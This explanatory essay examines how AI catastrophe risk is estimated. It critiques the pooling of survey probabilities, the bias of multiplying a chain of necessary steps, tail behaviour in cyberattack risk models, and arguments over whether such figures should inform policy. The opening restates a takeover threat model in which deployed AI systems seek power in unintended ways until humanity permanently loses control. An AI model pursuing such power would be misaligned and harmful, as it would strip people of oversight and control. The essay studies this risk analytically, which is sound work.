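1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a reasonable cost.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
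3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power permanently.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

The product was about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10%.

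In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI risk. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In one entry, a health economist estimated the risk from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%.

The essayist adapted Carlsmith's chain to the contest question by dropping the first step and the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AGI to destroy humanity. The essayist then asked readers of three online forums with an interest in AI risk for a probability for each step. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

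To combine the answers, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. They argued that the average number of civilisations in the galaxy can be large even when there is a good chance that there are none, because a few of the possible values are enormous.

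A single low answer can make a product of probabilities very small. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% can't raise that. As a result, about half of the essayist's 5,000 products were below 3%, which is the basis of the essay's main claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher.

The figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%, six times as high. Like the mean of a wide lognormal, it depends heavily on the highest values. Products above 35% made up 7.6% of the 5,000 but contributed roughly a third or more of the arithmetic mean. Unlike the upper tail of a lognormal, these products are calculated from respondents' actual answers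 and cannot exceed 100%.

### Why 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe

Readers of the essay correctly objected to the geometric mean. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those cases alone make the probability of catastrophe at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

One reader gave an example with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, and a player wins if both coins land heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and a player who does not know which should bet as if it were 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and a player who used it would turn down very good bets.

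The essayist and some readers defended the geometric mean for pooling forecasts. One reader cited two large comparisons in which it had beaten both the arithmetic mean and the median. The argument is reasonable when forecasters with similar information estimate the same quantity and differ mainly through error. The NRC staff used the geometric mean with their panel on pipe breaks for the same reason. But the defence has an exception for models that make mutually exclusive assumptions, where the arithmetic mean is correct. The essayist described the 5,000 products as different worlds that people might live in, and only one of those worlds can be real.

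Using the geometric mean keeps the essay's headline number from depending on a few high answers, but makes it depend on a few low ones. A single product of zero would make the mean zero. Because the method needed odds, the essayist changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. If the zeros had become 0.1% instead, every product containing one would have been ten times smaller. Removing the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, a check requested by a reader, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

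Mixing answers at random caused a further problem because it ignored the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose that Aida gives 10% for each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so if each is equally likely to be right, the average is 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from either of them gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the products contain at least one of Aida's low answers. But neither of them holds those mixed views, and they probably disagree about every step for the same underlying reason.

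The essayist's data show a milder version of this effect:

| How the respondents' answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. The essayist accepted that correlation was the essay's most important limitation, but considered an error of this size tolerable in an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten. That is fair for the geometric mean, but the correction moves the arithmetic mean from below the Future Fund's 15% to above it.

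The claim that the risk is probably below 3% is about the median, so the objections to the geometric mean do not affect it. However, the claim depends on which estimates are used. About half of the products were below 3% in the main analysis. That share dropped to between 35% and 40% when the essayist used only the self-described experts' estimates, or an adjusted version of the estimates by Carlsmith and ten reviewers, so in both of those checks the risk was probably above 3%.

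It is also unclear what the spread of answers measures. One reader imagined two respondents who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks controlling AI is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk, and does not know which. Both give the same survey answer, although only the second believes there is a good chance of living in a low-risk world. The spread of answers therefore cannot show how likely such a world is.

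The essay makes a good case for publishing the whole distribution. The essayist compared the problem to a house with a fire risk of about 10% a year. The true risk is 50% if one careless electrician did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The owner should find out who did the wiring before choosing between a new electrical system and a smoke alarm, but an insurer who cannot find out should still charge for a 10% risk.

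### How a chain of necessary steps can bias the result

Some readers objected to the chain itself, because a list of six things that must all happen tends to produce a low probability even when each step looks likely. If every step has a probability of 80%, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. An analyst could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe. If each of those has a probability of 80%, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

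Both lists would give the same answer if the conditional probabilities were accurate and no paths were missing. In practice, people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, so their answers for later steps are often too low. Respondents who are unsure also tend to stay near 50%, and six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%. A chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, some developers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak, and humanity might contain one AGI but fail to contain the next.

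As a test, the essayist merged some of the six steps to make a chain of four. Very low products became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed, which shows that the result did not depend on having exactly six steps. The test does not answer the objection, because the shorter chain still consisted only of things that had to happen for a catastrophe.

Nuclear plant analysts avoid much of this bias by adding up many accident sequences instead of fitting every accident into one chain. A valve failure and a pipe break, for example, both contribute to the total. A similar model of AI risk would have an OR gate at the top and several chains below it. As in a plant model, the chain with the widest uncertainty distribution would probably contribute most of the mean.

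The essay's data are best read as the answers of 42 people interested in AI risk, which imply an average probability of about 17% but cannot support a precise figure. In an earlier survey, from 2021, all 44 respondents worked on long-term AI risk, and the lowest estimate was 1.9%, above the essay's headline number.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Modellers have far more data on cybercrime than on AI takeover. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, it calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

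They first estimated these factors without AI, using past incidents, industry statistics and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain computer security test problems. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine human experts gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity experts.

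Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each probability, so no value could exceed 1. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, they used a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), names the lognormal and the gamma as alternatives for costs. The team used neither because they wanted to keep a single family of curves.

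Each run of the simulation picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's views together, unlike the contest essay's method. It also lets a single expert dominate the overall mean, as one specialist did in the NRC's mixture of pipe-break estimates.

The published charts show the mean, with bars for the interquartile range (the middle half of the distribution). For the human experts' estimates of ransomware damage, the top quarter of the values pulled the mean above the 75th percentile, the top of that range. For a lognormal, this happens only when the error factor is above about 9. The bars leave out the values that raise the mean, so readers cannot tell from the chart how high those values go. A 95th percentile and a tail share would show this better.

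The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI system became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen attackers use such a system. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times larger with the human experts' figures than with the simulated ones.

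In two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI systems of 2025 than with no AI. According to Murray and colleagues, part of the reason is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause some confusion and extra work. The other part is a tail effect, because the estimates without AI had wide, skewed ranges that the simulated experts often replaced with narrower, more symmetric ones.

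If a lognormal distribution keeps the same median but its error factor falls from 10 to 3, its mean falls by 53%. AI would then have to more than double the median damage to keep the mean unchanged. An analyst who compares two means should therefore check whether the medians moved in the same direction. If only the means changed, the cause may be the width of the ranges rather than the effect of AI.

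### What an upper limit on damage does

The PERT distribution keeps the tail of each quantity short. Its mean is

(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

and this rule fixes how skewed it can be. When the minimum and the best guess are both close to zero, the PERT is as skewed as possible, and its 95th percentile is then 3.5 times its median. The top 5% of values contribute 16% of its mean, about the same as for a lognormal with an error factor of 3. No choice of minimum and maximum can give a PERT distribution the tail of a lognormal with an error factor of 10.

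A limited tail doesn't always mean a lower estimate. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from an attack is $1 million, with a 95th percentile of $100 million, and the analyst reads the best guess as the mode. The two curves then give very different pictures:

| Damage per attack | PERT | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | about $29 million | $9 million |
| Mean | about $37 million | $26 million |
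| Maximum | about $220 million | none |

The PERT has no long tail, so the middle of the distribution must be higher for the 95th percentile to reach $100 million. This puts the expert's best guess below the 5th percentile of the fitted curve. For a range this wide, the PERT's mean depends less on extreme values but poorly summarises what the expert said. A modeller can detect the problem by comparing the fitted percentiles with the expert's own.

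The PERT above gives no probability to a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid and costs $100 billion, because that loss is above its maximum. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a loss would add $100 million to the expected damage per attack, nearly three times the mean in the table.

Murray and colleagues warn in the methodology paper that their approach probably underestimates total risk when damage has a fat tail. They asked experts to estimate the average damage and their uncertainty about that average, but not how much damage varies from one attack to another. A correct average includes the rare attacks that do a thousand times the usual damage, but an expert asked for an average may think of a typical attack and overlook the rare ones. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme losses separately, which would also let them report the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

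The models also omit one of the links in the invented chain. More people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the models don't connect these two factors within one expert's answers. A complete link between two factors multiplies the mean by 7.1 if both are lognormals with an error factor of 10, but by at most 1.7 if both are PERT distributions. The omission therefore matters less with the chosen curves than it would with wider ones.

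Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the results as a starting point for criticism. That is sensible, because only one of the nine scenarios had human estimates, and those came from nine people.

### High answers in forecasting surveys

In most surveys about AI catastrophe, each person gives a single probability. Researchers don't need to assume a distribution to summarize the answers, but they must choose whether to report the mean or the median, and a few high answers can largely determine the mean.

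The clearest case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was one in a million, while the highest answer was 10%.

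Even if 100 superforecasters had answered and the other 99 had all said one in a million, that single answer would have put the mean at 0.1%, a thousand times the median. The geometric mean would have been 1.1 in a million. For a world of 8 billion people, using the mean instead of the median would have raised the expected deaths from 8,000 to 8 million.

An analyst should first check whether the high answer is a mistake. In the contest essay's survey, some people typed "50%", some "50" and some "0.5" for the same probability. The essayist caught these errors with a check question at the end. An error by a factor of 100 in a low answer would hardly change the mean, but in a high answer it could determine almost all of it.

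If a high answer is sincere, the analyst should find out why the person gave it. The NRC's staff did this when one specialist expected large pipe breaks to be far more frequent than the rest of the panel did. The tournament gave participants months to persuade each other and paid those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. The mean then reflects a real disagreement that discussion did not resolve. Leaving out the high answer would treat the person who gave it as certainly wrong.

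Longer-term questions gave less extreme results. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that opposes the use of such figures by governments, gives the quartiles of the tournament's answers on AI extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

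These figures do not determine the mean. For the AI experts, it could be as low as 3.8% if everyone in each quarter of the group gave the lowest answer possible for that quarter, or as high as 29% if everyone in the top quarter was certain of extinction. A reader who wants the mean therefore needs the individual answers in the top quarter, which a chart of quartiles leaves out.

Later surveys of AI researchers show the same gap between mean and median. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. The mean was about 2.9 times the median, close to the ratio for a lognormal with an error factor of 11. This comparison only indicates the size of the gap, since the survey answers come from different people and none can exceed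 100%.

Headlines of "5%" and "14%" can therefore describe the same survey. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is the right probability for someone who considers each respondent equally likely to be correct, but a survey gives little reason to assume this. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer, and critics have faulted the AI Impacts surveys for this kind of bias. A few more respondents from one side of the debate would move the mean by several points.

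### Are the probabilities too weakly grounded to use?

Some critics object to the probability estimates themselves, whichever average a survey reports. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but argues that governments should not base burdensome restrictions on estimates of extinction from AI. An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can justify one for a large asteroid impact with physics and the record of thousands of small impacts. There are no close precedents for extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment.

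A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. The essay describes two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second therefore exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to show, with 95% confidence, that the first is better under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

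Forecasters also have a reason to lean towards high answers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but almost no penalty for assigning 1% to an event that never happens. According to the essay, a scoring rule also rewards people for reporting the mean of a wide range of beliefs, though the median might be closer to what they would call their true belief.

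The last point is weaker than the others, because the mean is the right figure to report for a decision about expected losses. The point about track records is much harder to answer, because the mean of a wide distribution depends on its highest values, and a person's past forecasts cannot show whether they exaggerate rare disasters.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, critics cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would make matters worse, as the essay claims. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. This political principle does not show that the risk is low. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on the developers of a dangerous technology could accept all the essay's evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

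The essay also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the chance of an error in the risk assessment often dominates when a risk is small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole model of the invented chain is wrong and that the true frequency is 0.01 per year. That possibility alone contributes 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, as much as the chain's median. But the 1% is a guess that no one can derive from a model, so the most important number may have the least evidence behind it.

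Murray and colleagues defend quantification on different grounds. Saying that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, the modellers know they have to revise something. Numbers for each step also show where experts disagree. This defence works for cyberattacks, which happen often enough for security companies to notice a change, but not for extinction, because no one would be left to correct the model.

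A workshop of 22 experts reached a cautious view of the methods now available. The workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), explains that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. This is reasonable for a reactor but not for a general-purpose AI system that people use in countless settings. According to the report, research on catastrophic AI risk also remains mostly qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios, and experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. Several of the people who built the cyberattack models co-wrote the report, so outsiders are not the only ones with these doubts.

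Even so, companies may have to produce estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define these. In one framework they describe, which adapts PRA to AI, analysts report risk in bands and record the assumptions behind them. Bands avoid false precision, but analysts must still choose which average to use. If each band covers a factor of ten, the invented chain's two means, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.3 × 10⁻³ per year, fall into different bands, although they differ only because of an assumption about a shared judgment.

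The critics advise choosing policies that would be worthwhile across the whole range of plausible estimates, including very low ones. In the invented chain, a safeguard that is worthwhile at a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year can be justified without agreement about the upper tail. The justification for one that is worthwhile only at 6.3 × 10⁻³ per year depends heavily on cases to which the expert gave a probability of 0.26%. Its supporters should be able to explain why they think there could realistically be several serious attempts a year, with AI making the difference in half of them.
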